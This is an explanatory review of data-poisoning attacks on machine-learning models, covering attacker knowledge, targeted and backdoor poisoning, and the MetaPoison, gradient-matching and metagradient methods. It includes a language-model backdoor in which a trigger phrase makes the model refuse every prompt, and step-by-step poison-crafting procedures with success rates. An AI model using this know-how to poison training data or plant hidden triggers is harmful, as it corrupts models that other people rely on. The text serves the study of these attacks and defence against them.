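# Detecting data poisoning crafted without knowledge of the victim's training procedure

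## What can an attacker know about the training they want to corrupt?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. An attacker adds or alters some training examples, someone else trains a model on the resulting data, and the model misbehaves in a way the attacker chose. According to NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, the first known case dates from 2006, when researchers misled a program that generated signatures for computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008. In 2017 researchers taught an image classifier to misread any picture that carried a small patch.

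Large language models have given attackers more opportunities. Organisations usually collect the example conversations for these models through crowdsourcing or from open-source communities, and *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such data is hard to vet. Someone who slips examples into such a collection rarely sees the training that follows. They do not choose the settings or the random numbers, and they may not even know which model will be trained on the data. But they can run a similar training themselves beforehand and keep the data changes that worked. How good this rehearsal is depends on how much they know about the real training.

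### How training works

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, its *parameters* or weights. Its *architecture* is the layout of the layers and their connections. A *loss* measures how far the network's output lies from the wanted answer. The *gradient* of the loss gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter grew a little. *Gradient descent* moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

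$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \alpha_k \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta_k)$$

Here $\theta_k$ denotes all the parameters after $k$ steps, $\mathcal{L}$ the training loss and $\alpha_k$ the step size, or learning rate. Data poisoning affects the parameters only through this formula. Every training example contributes to the gradient, so changing an example changes the step.

Training is random in several ways. A network that learns from scratch starts from random numbers (*random initialisation*). At each step, the training program computes the gradient on a small random sample of the dataset (a *mini-batch*), because using the whole dataset would take too long. With images, it commonly shifts, crops or mirrors each picture at random before use (*augmentation*). A single number, the *seed*, usually determines all these random choices. Changing only the seed produces a model with different parameters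 from the same data. The person running the training also sets *hyperparameters* such as the learning rate, the batch size and the number of passes over the data.

Language models learn in stages. *Pretraining* trains the network to predict the next word or word fragment in a vast body of text. *Supervised fine-tuning* then trains the pretrained weights further on a much smaller set of prompts and desired responses. In research on image classifiers, "fine-tuning" often has a narrower meaning. The survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) describes it as training only a final classifier on top of a fixed feature extractor. A result about fine-tuning in one field therefore may not hold in the other.

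Many people fine-tune language models with *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation), which keeps each large weight matrix $W$ fixed and learns a small correction to it, $W' = W + BA$. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds nearly 16.8 million numbers, while a $B$ with eight columns and an $A$ with eight rows together hold 65,536. Training usually starts with $B$ at zero and $A$ at random values, so the starting point is partly random even when everyone knows $W$.

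### Poisons and their aims

A *poison* is a training example that an attacker has added or altered to change what the trained model does. The *victim* is the person or organisation that trains on it, and the *victim model* is the resulting model. Attackers pursue three aims.

*Targeted poisoning* makes the model misclassify one or a few chosen inputs. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an attacker who wants a luggage scanner to classify one particular suitcase as safe, without changing the suitcase. The attacker has to know in advance what the target looks like, and Cinà and colleagues warn that an attack made for one test image is not expected to work on others, even of the same class.

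A *backdoor* is behaviour that a model shows only when the input contains a chosen feature, the *trigger*. *Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that refuses every prompt containing the phrase "Current year: 2024" and answers everything else normally. The attacker creates this backdoor by pairing prompts that contain the phrase with a stock refusal in the training data. Unlike targeted poisoning, this works on inputs the attacker has never seen, but the attacker must either place the trigger in them later or choose a trigger that ordinary users will supply.

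*Indiscriminate poisoning* lowers the model's overall accuracy. In one early attack recounted by NIST, attackers sent a spam filter junk mail full of words from legitimate correspondence until it began to block legitimate mail. Such damage usually shows up in the victim's ordinary performance measurements. Targeted poisons and backdoors leave those measurements almost unchanged and are harder to defend against. Terminology varies, and the survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) uses the term "targeted backdoor poisoning", where "targeted" means only that the attacker chose the misbehaviour.

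A *clean-label poison* is one whose label or answer looks correct to a human reader. In the luggage example, a person who checks every training image finds each label correct, because the attacker made only slight changes to the pixels and left the labels alone. The refusals in the example from Muhamed and colleagues are not clean-label, because anyone who reads them can see that the question being refused is harmless.

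The *poison budget* is the number or share of examples that the attacker controls. Geiping and colleagues altered 0.1% of ImageNet's more than a million labelled photographs, or over a thousand images. In *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for fine-tuned language models, a typical budget is 10 poisoned pairs. That is about 1% of the examples but 1.8% of the text, some 3,000 word fragments out of 171,000. A percentage for language data can therefore refer to either examples or text. If the claim in the title of *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) is right, the share may not be the right measure at all.

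The *attack success rate* is the share of test inputs on which the trained model does what the attacker wanted. Muhamed and colleagues write it for backdoors as

$$\text{ASR}(S) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x \in T} \mathbb{1}\big[f_S(\tau(x)) \text{ exhibits } y_{\text{tgt}}\big]$$

where $S$ is the set of poisons, $f_S$ the model trained on the clean data plus $S$, $T$ a set of test inputs kept out of training, $\tau$ the operation that inserts the trigger, and $y_{\text{tgt}}$ the behaviour that the attacker wants. The bracket counts 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Targeted poisoning has only one test input, so researchers count over trained models instead. Geiping and colleagues drew 10 random combinations of poisons and target, trained 8 fresh victim models for each, and averaged over the 80 outcomes. A backdoor rate of 80% means that the model obeys on four triggered inputs in five. A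 targeted rate of 80% means that four victims in five end up with a model that makes the one mistake.

### Poisoning as a two-level problem

The attacker chooses data changes that minimise the attacker's loss on the trained model, while that model is itself whatever minimises the training loss on the changed data. Geiping and colleagues state it, for images, in this form:

$$\min_{\Delta \in \mathcal{C}} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}\big(\theta(\Delta)\big) \quad \text{such that} \quad \theta(\Delta) \in \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i + \Delta_i, \theta),\, y_i\big)$$

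The $N$ training examples are images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, and $F$ is the network. The change to image $i$ is $\Delta_i$, which is zero for every image outside the attacker's budget. $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of permitted changes, such as those that move no pixel by more than 8 or 16 on the usual 0 to 255 scale. The right-hand side is the victim's ordinary training. Words can't be changed by small numerical amounts, so an attacker poisoning text usually adds whole examples, and the victim trains on the clean and poison sets together.

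The aims differ only in the attacker's loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$. For targeted poisoning, it is the loss on the target input, computed with the wrong label that the attacker wants. For a backdoor, it is the same kind of loss over many triggered inputs. The attacker can let the rest of the training succeed, and Cinà and colleagues add the ordinary loss on clean inputs so that the model still works on them. For indiscriminate poisoning, the attacker tries to raise the loss on clean inputs while the victim tries to lower it, so the two levels directly oppose each other.

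Solving the formula takes a great deal of computation, because testing one candidate change exactly means training a model to the end. Muhamed and colleagues calculate that there are about $10^{21}$ ways to pick 9 poisons from 900 candidates, while an attacker can perhaps manage a few hundred training runs. Geiping and colleagues judge that following the gradient back through an entire training run is intractable for deep networks. Their shortcut, gradient matching, alters the poisons so that training on them moves the parameters in the same direction as minimizing the attacker's loss would.

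There is a second difficulty, which the notation hides. A deep network has no single minimum that every training run reaches. The model that comes out depends on the starting weights, the seed, the batch order and the rest. If $\omega$ stands for all of these together, an attacker who does not know $\omega$ can only choose changes that work well on average over the values they think plausible:

$$\min_{\Delta \in \mathcal{C}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\omega \sim q}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}\big(\theta(\Delta, \omega)\big)\big]$$

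Here $q$ is the attacker's guess about the victim's training. If the attacker knows everything about that training, $q$ is a single point, and the rehearsal reproduces the real run apart from small numerical differences between machines. The less the attacker knows, the more spread out $q$ is. The eight newly trained victim models per case in *Witches' Brew* are a small sample from such a spread, which is narrow when all eight share an architecture and a training recipe.

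### Degrees of knowledge

Security researchers call attackers white-box, gray-box or black-box when they have full, partial or minimal knowledge. The table gives an example of each. The example for partial knowledge is the main setting of Geiping and colleagues, who attack image classifiers trained from scratch. The last column describes an attacker who can only submit data to a fine-tuning service and query the resulting model.

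| | Full knowledge | Partial knowledge (Geiping and colleagues) | Fine-tuning service only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | All of it | The images to be altered; the rest is not needed | The attacker's own upload; not other customers' data |
| Architecture | Known | Known | Hidden, apart from what the provider publishes |
| Starting weights | Known | Unknown, random for each victim | Hidden, unless the base model is public |
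| Seed | Known | Unknown | Unknown |
| Batch order | Known | Unknown | Unknown |
| Augmentation | Known, with every random draw | Draws unknown; the attacker imitates common kinds | Unknown |
| Hyperparameters | Known | Not given; the attacker relies on common practice | Only those that the customer may set |
| Defences | Known | Not part of the stated assumptions | Unknown |

Few real attackers have full knowledge, but researchers study it as the worst case. NIST's definition of full knowledge includes knowing the defences, because a defence that fails once the attacker has read its description offers little protection.

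The phrase "no knowledge of the training procedure" comes from *Witches' Brew*, and the middle column shows how much the attacker still knows. Geiping and colleagues mean that the attacker does not know the initialisation, the mini-batches or the augmentation. In the same paragraph, they assume the attacker knows the victim's architecture and call the setting gray-box. The attacker also uses textbook knowledge of training, randomly shifting, cropping and mirroring the poisons while making them, on the reasonable assumption that the victim will do something similar.

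One test in the same paper comes closer to the literal meaning. Geiping and colleagues made poisons with ResNet-18, a common image network, and uploaded the poisoned ImageNet to Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains a model without revealing how. The attacker's label was among the model's top five guesses in all 5 runs, but it ranked first, which is what the main experiments count as success, in only 1. The test used a single target and allowed pixel changes of up to 32 steps, at least twice the limit in the paper's other ImageNet tests. The result makes poisoning without knowledge of the architecture credible for images, but five runs on one target are far too few to estimate a success rate.

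Papers on language models tend to describe what the attacker cannot *control* rather than what the attacker does not know. An attacker who cannot set the learning rate, for example, may still know it or guess it closely. In *PoisonForge*, the attacker cannot alter the base model's weights, the training algorithm or the order of the data. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026), which uses a writing style as the trigger, the attacker is an outside data supplier with no control over the architecture, training pipeline or hyperparameters. That paper makes no claim about extreme settings such as very few training steps. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) observes that many data-poisoning papers assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure, which lets the attacker test the poisons beforehand.

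If the victim fine-tunes a public base model and the attacker guesses which one, the attacker also knows the exact starting weights, which they wouldn't know if the victim trained from scratch. The attacker still doesn't know the batch order, the hyperparameters or, with LoRA, the random initial values of one small matrix.

An attacker using a fine-tuning service cannot see inside the model but may be able to submit poisons, query the result, adjust the poisons and submit again. Muhamed and colleagues call this oracle-only access, because each run returns only a success rate. A supplier who plants data in a public collection may know the architecture and still get no such feedback from the victim, so the service's user is not worse off in every respect. Labels like "black-box" obscure these differences. Cinà and colleagues apply the word to attackers who make their poisons on a *surrogate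 model*, a stand-in for the victim model, with partial knowledge of the real one. NIST classifies the same technique as gray-box. It is safer to check which rows of the table the attacker in each experiment could fill in.

### What the defender sees

The defender is in nearly the opposite position. A victim who trains in-house has the whole dataset, including the poisons, and knows the architecture, the seed and every setting. Cinà and colleagues note that a defender may also have a separate set of clean examples, control over the training procedure, and the parameters of the finished model. But only the attacker knows the trigger $\tau$ and the behaviour $y_{\text{tgt}}$, so the defender can't measure the attack success rate. Targeted poisoning has no trigger, so the defender would have to find the one targeted input among all those the model might ever receive.

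The defender also does not know whether the data is poisoned at all. Good accuracy on clean test data does not rule out poisoning, since targeted and backdoor attacks are designed to preserve it. Searching the dataset and finding nothing does not rule it out either, because the dataset may contain a kind of poison that the search was not designed to detect.

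## How does simulated training show which data to change?

To improve a poison, an attacker has to know whether brightening or darkening each pixel would lower the attacker's loss on the finished model. The pixels affect that loss only through the victim's training, so the attacker has to work out what training would do with them. Working with image classifiers, researchers have found three practical ways to do this. The attacker can follow a few steps of training, compare gradients at one trained model, or follow an entire training run.

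### Why nobody solves the two-level problem directly

By the chain rule, the derivative that the attacker needs is a product of two factors:

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}}{d\Delta} = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta)^\top \, \frac{d\theta}{d\Delta}$$

The first factor is a gradient that any training program can compute from the target image and the wrong label. The second, which is harder to compute, is how much each trained parameter would change if a pixel changed slightly.

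If training ended at an exact minimum, calculus would supply the answer. The gradient of the training loss is zero at a minimum. After a small change to a pixel it must be zero again at the new minimum, and this condition determines how the parameters move:

$$\frac{d\theta}{d\Delta} = -H^{-1}\,\frac{\partial^2 \mathcal{L}}{\partial\theta\,\partial\Delta}$$

Here $H$, the *Hessian*, is the table of second derivatives of the training loss for every pair of parameters. A network with ten million parameters has a Hessian with $10^{14}$ entries. *Penalty Method for Inversion-Free Deep Bilevel Optimization* (2019) states that gradient-based methods have to compute the product of the inverse Hessian with a gradient, which often takes a lot of time and memory. Some methods approximate this product without writing out the table. But Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training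 with Metagradient Descent*, point out that these approximations are reliable only when the loss is strongly convex, which means bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. The loss of a deep network does not have this shape, and its Hessian may have no inverse.

Two-level problems are NP-hard even when the upper level is linear and the lower level quadratic, so no known algorithm solves all of them in a reasonable time. This result concerns the worst case, so approximations may still work well enough on ordinary networks and datasets.

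According to the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), the first attacks avoided the difficulty by targeting classical models, whose training problem has an exact solution, unlike that of neural networks. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) replaced the exact solution with a run of gradient descent and differentiated backwards through its steps. The paper presents this as the first poisoning attack able to target neural networks without a surrogate model, although the survey notes that the experiments covered only a single-layer network. The method failed on deep networks, and its inventors concluded that such networks resist poisoning better than other learning algorithms do.

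Attackers of deep networks therefore turned to *feature collision*, which involves no simulated training. The attacker alters a training image until the network's last internal layer represents it almost exactly as it represents the target image. If the victim then trains only the final classifier, it cannot separate the two images. The collision disappears if the victim trains from scratch, because the network learns new internal layers. In 2020, researchers tried such poisons on networks trained from scratch, and no attack succeeded at any poison budget tested.

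### MetaPoison: two steps of look-ahead

That test comes from Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, who returned to simulated training but kept the simulation very short. They take a partly trained surrogate model, let it make a few ordinary training steps on data that includes the poisons, measure the attacker's loss afterwards, and differentiate back through those steps. With two steps, the calculation is

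$$\theta_1 = \theta_0 - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta_0, \Delta), \qquad \theta_2 = \theta_1 - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta_1, \Delta)$$

$$\Delta \leftarrow \Delta - \beta\, \nabla_\Delta \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta_2)$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate of the simulated training and $\beta$ the size of the change to the poisons. Both training steps use gradients computed from the poisoned images, so $\theta_2$ is an explicit function of their pixels and no Hessian has to be inverted. The last line changes each pixel in the direction that lowers the attacker's loss two steps later. Afterwards the attacker trims the changes back to the permitted size, in this case 8 steps of brightness per pixel and a slight shift of colour.

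Two steps are a tiny part of the real training, in which victims made 200 passes over 50,000 images in batches of 125, or 80,000 steps. Huang and colleagues give three reasons for looking no further ahead. Earlier theory shows that, under mild conditions, the error of a short look-ahead shrinks exponentially as steps are added. Rounding errors grow with every step. A derivative taken through one long run also fits the poisons to the chance details of that run. Their measurements mostly agree with this. One step produced worse poisons, two to nine steps worked about equally well, and twelve did slightly better.

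Poisons can work even if they don't change the target's label within the two simulated training steps. Huang and colleagues used an attacker's loss that falls below zero once the model makes the wanted mistake. In one example, the average loss over the surrogates fell from about 9 to about 4 while they were making the poisons, and never reached zero. Victims trained to completion on the same poisons did make the mistake, because thousands of small effects added up during training. The surrogates' loss is therefore a poor measure of how well the poisons work. It stopped improving after about 25 rounds, but the poisons' success on fresh victims kept rising up to round 200. To measure that success, an attacker has to train some test victims to completion.

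### How averaging replaces knowledge of the victim's parameters

A single surrogate is not enough, because poisons made on one network became fitted to its parameters at that point in training and had no effect on new networks. Huang and colleagues therefore used 24 surrogates at once and staggered them, so that the first had trained for one epoch (a full pass over the dataset), the second for two, and so on. In each round they ran the two-step look-ahead on every surrogate, averaged the 24 losses and updated the poisons once. Then they trained each surrogate for one more epoch on clean data, restarting any that had reached the end of the range from new random weights. After 60 rounds, the poisons had been adjusted against 1,440 different sets of parameters.

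This procedure estimates the expected loss $\mathbb{E}_{\omega \sim q}[\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}]$ from the attacker's two-level problem by averaging over surrogates, each with randomly drawn starting weights and batch order. A change that lowers the loss for two dozen random networks at all stages of training will probably lower it for another network of the same kind, even if the attacker never sees that network's parameters. The surrogates are staggered across stages of training because the attacker does not know when a given poison will appear in the victim's batches, and it appears again in every epoch.

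The argument holds only if the victim resembles the surrogates. Averaging over seeds accounts for an unknown seed, but to account for an unknown architecture or learning rate, the attacker has to vary those too. However, Huang and colleagues found that many of their poisons also worked on victims with other settings.

The evidence is stronger for using many surrogates than for restarting them from new weights. Success clearly rose with the number of surrogates and levelled off at around 24. Restarting the surrogates, instead of reusing their original weights, raised average success from 51% to 60% over 100 victim trainings. Huang and colleagues call this gain modest but significant. But if each figure rests on 100 trainings, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 7 points, so the benefit of restarting is plausible but not well established.

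### What MetaPoison achieved, and at what cost

Huang and colleagues ran most of their tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training. For each pair of classes, they chose 10 target images and trained 6 victim networks from scratch per target. With 1% of the training images poisoned, between 40% and 90% of the victims gave the target the attacker's label, depending on the architecture and the classes. Some attacks succeeded with only 0.01% of the images poisoned, or five photographs. When the victim started from a pretrained network that the attacker also had, about 25 poisoned images were enough for every attack to succeed.

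These victims may have been easier to poison than typical ones. By default they trained without augmentation, and in the training curves the paper shows, both the poisoned and clean networks reached only about 80% test accuracy. Later experiments on the same dataset commonly use models above 90%. Adding augmentation lowered the attack's success rate somewhat but did not stop it.

The attacker can put any loss into the outer problem, so the method also works for aims that feature collision cannot achieve. In one test, poisons from the target's own class pushed the target out of that class. Someone might use this to evade face recognition by submitting altered photographs of themselves beforehand. With 10% of the data poisoned, the attack worked on all victims for one class and 95% for another. Trying to lower the model's overall accuracy was much less effective, adding only a few percentage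 points of error. Huang and colleagues suggest that a loss over many different images requires too much of the same poisons.

In a side experiment, 500 poisons picked at random from 5,000 made together worked better than 500 made as a set of that size. So each poison apparently contributes on its own, and the attack can still work if the victim collects only some of the planted images. This is also why the paper's results for different budgets come from subsets of a common pool of 5,000.

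Making 500 poisons took about 6 hours on one graphics processor with a small network, but larger models require far more computation. Geiping and colleagues estimated that one set of poisons takes the equivalent of about 8,900 epochs of ordinary training. Each of the 60 rounds takes 24 surrogates through two look-ahead steps and one clean update. Each step requires roughly as much computation as a pass over the whole dataset, and differentiating through the steps doubles that, for a total of 8,640 epochs. The rest come from training the surrogates to their staggered starting points. If a victim trains for 200 epochs, attacking one target takes as much computation as about 45 complete trainings. All five developers of MetaPoison also worked on Geiping's later paper, so the estimate does not come from outsiders promoting a rival method. They estimated that poisoning ImageNet this way would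 take more than 500 days on one graphics processor.

### Gradient matching: a disguised version of the target

Geiping and colleagues started from an attacker without restrictions, who would put the target image into the training data with the wrong label. Ordinary training would then lower the attacker's loss. An attacker who cannot insert the mislabelled image can still try to alter other images so that they have the same effect on the parameters. Ideally, the gradient of the altered images would equal the gradient of the mislabelled target throughout training. This is not feasible because gradients are far larger at some stages of training than at others, so Geiping and colleagues require only that the two gradients point the same way.

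*Cosine similarity* measures this. It is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. The attacker minimises

$$\mathcal{B}(\Delta, \theta) = 1 - \frac{g_{\text{target}} \cdot g_{\text{poisons}}}{\|g_{\text{target}}\|\,\|g_{\text{poisons}}\|}$$

where $g_{\text{target}}$ is the gradient of the loss on the target with the label that the attacker wants for it, and $g_{\text{poisons}}$ is the sum of the loss gradients of the $P$ altered images with their own labels. Both are gradients with respect to the parameters, at the values $\theta$. The dot denotes the inner product, and the double bars the length of a vector.

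A two-parameter model is enough to show the effect. Logistic regression with weights $w$ gives an input $x$ the label $y$ (1 or −1) with probability $1/(1+e^{-y\,w\cdot x})$. The gradient of its loss on one example is $-y\,x/(1+e^{y\,w\cdot x})$, which is $-y\,x/2$ at $w=(0,0)$. Suppose the target is $(1,2)$ and the attacker wants it to receive the label −1. The gradient the attacker wants is then $(0.5, 1)$. The attacker controls one training example, $(2,0)$ with the correct label −1, and may change each coordinate by at most 0.5. The table shows the effect of one training step of size 1 on each version of the example.

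| Training example, labelled −1 | Gradient at zero weights | Cosine with the wanted gradient | Probability of the wrong label for the target after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean: (2, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Poisoned: (1.5, 0.5) | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| The target itself, mislabelled: (1, 2) | (0.5, 1) | 1 | 0.92 |

The probability is 0.5 before the step. The poisoned example has a shorter gradient than the clean one, so it moves the weights less, but it changes the target's prediction more because its gradient points in a more effective direction. The mislabelled target would have a much larger effect, but the attacker's limit of 0.5 rules it out. Attackers compensate for such limits by altering hundreds of images whose gradients add up.

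In one respect, the small model makes the attack easier than it would be on a deep network. The gradient of a logistic model on an example is always a multiple of $x$, whatever the weights are, so two examples whose gradients align at zero weights stay aligned throughout training. In a deep network, the direction of each gradient depends on all the parameters, so an alignment that the attacker arranges at one setting of the parameters may weaken or vanish at another.

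### How the attacker brews the poisons

The full procedure needs one surrogate, which the attacker never retrains:

1. Take a network that has finished training on clean data and keep its parameters fixed.
2. Choose $P$ training images from the class that the target is supposed to be mistaken for.
3. Give each image a random starting change within the permitted limit.
4. Randomly shift, crop and perhaps mirror the altered images, compute $\mathcal{B}$, and find its derivative with respect to every pixel.
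5. Change the pixels in the direction that lowers $\mathcal{B}$, trim the changes back to the limit, and return to step 4, for 250 rounds in total.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 from eight random starts and keep the poisons with the lowest $\mathcal{B}$.

This attack needs less computation for several reasons. The attacker computes gradients only for the poisons and the target, and doesn't have to differentiate through look-ahead steps. For a popular dataset, the attacker can also download the trained network in step 1, as Geiping and colleagues did for ImageNet. Their attack took less than four hours on one graphics processor, over 3,000 times less than their estimate for MetaPoison.

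Augmentation in step 4 proved essential. In tests on CIFAR-10 with 1% of images poisoned, all attacks succeeded when neither side used augmentation. The success rate fell to 32.5% when only the victim used it, and rose to 91.25% when the attacker imitated the augmentation while making the poisons. A change that fools the network only when the image is in one exact position is of little use once the victim moves the image. By optimising over random positions, the attacker averages over the victim's random draws, much as Huang and colleagues averaged over networks, but with far less computation.

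The restarts in step 6 take little computation and guard against unlucky starting points, from which the optimisation can end in a poor solution. Comparing $\mathcal{B}$ across eight attempts identifies those cases without training a victim. Adding more surrogates also helped, but Geiping and colleagues describe the gain as modest and the extra computation as high, and they used only one surrogate for ImageNet.

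On CIFAR-10, again at 1%, gradient matching succeeded in 90% of cases against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, compared with 42.5% for MetaPoison and 1.25% for feature collision. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to MetaPoison, whose settings had been tuned for smaller pixel changes together with a colour shift. Geiping and colleagues acknowledge that other settings might have helped it. Gradient matching's success rate depends heavily on how far the attacker may change the pixels. On a public benchmark of 100 fixed cases with half the pixel limit, it succeeded 45% of the time against the same architecture, while the four older attacks tested there never succeeded.

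### What the descent proposition guarantees

Geiping and colleagues support the method with a short theorem. Let $\gamma_k$ be the angle, at training step $k$, between the gradient of the attacker's loss and the gradient of the victim's training loss. Let $M$ be a bound on how fast the gradient of the attacker's loss can change as the parameters move. One step of ordinary gradient descent on the training loss then lowers the attacker's loss if

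$$\alpha_k M < \cos(\gamma_k)\,\frac{\|\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta_k)\|}{\|\nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta_k)\|}$$

(The paper states the fraction upside down, but the proof in its appendix derives it as given here.) The condition requires the angle between the two gradients to be less than 90° and the step to be short enough not to overshoot. If, in addition, the angle stays clearly below 90° from some step onwards and the steps do not shrink too fast, the gradient of the attacker's loss tends to zero, and the victim unknowingly ends up at a stationary point of that loss.

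The loss is level at a stationary point, but the theorem does not guarantee that it is low there, so the target may still receive its correct label. The theorem also covers only plain gradient descent on the full dataset, whereas real victims use random batches and more elaborate update rules.

The theorem depends mostly on the assumption about the angle, which the procedure does not guarantee. The attacker aligns the gradients only at the finished surrogate's parameters, while the theorem requires alignment at nearly all the parameters that the victim passes through from a random start. The attacker also aligns only the gradient of the poisons, while the theorem concerns the gradient of the entire training set, which is mostly clean images.

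The case for the method is empirical. Geiping and colleagues tracked the cosine while training a clean and a poisoned ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. It was positive early in training for both models. It then turned negative in the clean model, so further training worked against the attacker, but stayed positive to the end in the poisoned one. This is only one pair of models, but it shows that an alignment made at a single point can persist through a whole training run that the attacker never observed.

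### ImageNet, and how much the target matters

The attack reliably compromised standard networks trained from random weights when it altered 0.1% of ImageNet's images by at most 8 steps per pixel. With 0.05% of the images, it still succeeded against a ResNet-18 in 80% of cases, or eight models out of ten. Geiping and colleagues trained only one victim for each of the ten targets, compared with eight per target on CIFAR-10, because training on ImageNet takes a lot of compute.

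The budget is also large relative to a single class. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and Huang and colleagues note that in datasets of this kind, one class holds only about 0.1% of the images. All the poisons come from the class that the attacker wants the target mistaken for. If that class is Labrador retrievers, a budget of 0.1% means altering nearly every Labrador photograph, and the half-sized budget means altering about half of them. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, a budget of 1% is a tenth of one class.

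Ten targets is a small sample, given how much targets differ. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, repeated the attack on a much larger scale. They took 100 photographs of aeroplanes from the CIFAR-10 test set and tried to make victims mistake each one for each of the nine other classes. This made 900 attacks, each tested on eight victims. The average success rate was 78.94%, in line with the earlier results, but individual attacks varied widely. About 59% succeeded on all eight victims, while 17% succeeded on fewer than 40% of them.

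Much of this variation can be predicted without poisoning any data. Xu and colleagues trained 100 clean networks from different random starts and recorded, over all epochs, how often they classified a given test image correctly. Attacks on images that the networks often got wrong succeeded 93.83% of the time on average. For images that the networks classified correctly very consistently, the rate fell as low as 47.28% for some of the labels the attacker wanted. This is probably because an image near the border between two classes needs only a small push to be misclassified. An attacker who can choose among several targets can use the same measurement to pick an easy one, but the luggage smuggler from the earlier example has no such choice because he needs one particular suitcase to be misclassified.

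### Metagradient descent: following the whole training run

MetaPoison simulates two training steps ahead and gradient matching uses gradients at a single point, but Engstrom and colleagues showed that an attacker can compute the exact effect of the poisons through every step of a training run. *Metagradient* is their term for the derivative of the finished model's behaviour with respect to the training data or any other training setting.

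Write $s_t$ for everything that the training program carries forward after step $t$, which includes the parameters and any running averages. One training step turns $s_t$ into $s_{t+1} = h_t(s_t, z)$, where $z$ stands for the poisons. If $\phi$ is the final loss that the attacker cares about and $T$ the number of steps, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d\phi}{dz} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\partial \phi(s_T)}{\partial s_t} \cdot \frac{\partial h_{t-1}(s_{t-1}, z)}{\partial z}$$

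Each term is the direct effect of the poisons on one training step, multiplied by the effect of that step's result on the finished model. A program can compute the terms one at a time, from the last step back to the first.

Memory is the obstacle because the calculation needs the states in reverse order, while training produces them in forward order. Recording every intermediate number would take terabytes even for a toy network that reads handwritten digits. Saving only the state after each step takes less memory, but it still means storing thousands of copies of the model.

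Engstrom and colleagues save a few states and recreate the others when needed. With a fixed seed, restarting training from a saved state reproduces the later states exactly. Their algorithm, REPLAY, divides the run into $k$ segments and saves only the state at the start of each. It then divides the last segment the same way, and continues until it holds $k$ consecutive states. After working backwards through these, it deletes them and moves on to the ones before. For a run of $T$ steps, it holds about $k\log_k T$ states at a time and repeats the training about $\log_k T$ times. For 1,024 steps, $k=2$ requires 20 stored states and ten repetitions, while $k=32$ requires 64 stored states and two repetitions. The backward calculation adds two to three times the work of an ordinary backward pass.

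Fixing the seed only makes one simulated run repeatable. The attacker still doesn't know the victim's seed. For their poisoning attack, Engstrom and colleagues trained a new model from random weights, on newly shuffled data, before each change to the poisons. The poisons therefore had to work across a series of random runs. MetaPoison achieves the same averaging over unknown randomness with its 24 surrogates.

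On standard training procedures, exact derivatives were often infinite or useless. A derivative describes the effect of an infinitely small change, so if the final loss varies erratically as the data changes, the derivative is a poor guide to the effect of a change large enough to matter. Engstrom and colleagues test for this by training three models, one on the original data and two on data with progressively larger changes in the same random direction, and checking whether the parameters keep moving the same way. They used the test to find modifications that make training smoother in this sense, such as wider networks, condensing image regions by averaging instead of taking the maximum, and a smaller scale for the final output. The smoothest versions lost little accuracy.

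They then used metagradients for indiscriminate poisoning, at which MetaPoison had done poorly. The attacker could replace 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images, or 2.5%, and tried to raise the loss on a separate set of clean images. Accuracy on test images fell from 92% to 78%, which is lower than the 83% that a single-layer network reaches when trained on clean data. The best previous attack, Gradient Cancelling, first looks for parameters that perform poorly and then for poisons that would make training converge to them. Under the same conditions, it lowered accuracy by less than one point. Its original paper had reported a larger drop, but allowed poisons to take values that no real image has.

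The difference between 14 points and less than one is too large for tuning to explain. It also weakens the case Huang and colleagues made for short look-aheads, which was that long simulations would accumulate numerical errors and fit the poisons to a single run. Smoother training and a new random start for each change appear to deal with both problems. But nobody has yet made a direct comparison, because Engstrom and colleagues did not attempt a targeted attack.

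Their attacker also had more freedom than the one in *Witches' Brew*. It could give the poisons any valid pixel values and change their labels, even to mixtures of several classes. These are not clean-label poisons, and a person looking through the images might well notice them. The attacker was also given the victim's learning algorithm.

That last assumption may not hold, since a victim has no reason to train in the smooth way that suits the attacker. Engstrom and colleagues therefore put the finished poisons into the data for a standard training procedure without the modifications. Accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%, so about two thirds of the damage remained.

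## Do the poisons still work when the real training differs from the simulation?

Papers on poisoning often conflate two claims. The first is that poisons still work when the victim repeats the attacker's training recipe with a new random seed. The second is that they still work when the victim uses an architecture or training procedure the attacker did not simulate. Researchers have tested both on image classifiers since 2020. The evidence for the first claim is good, but the second holds for some combinations and fails badly for others.

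### Why poisons can work on other networks

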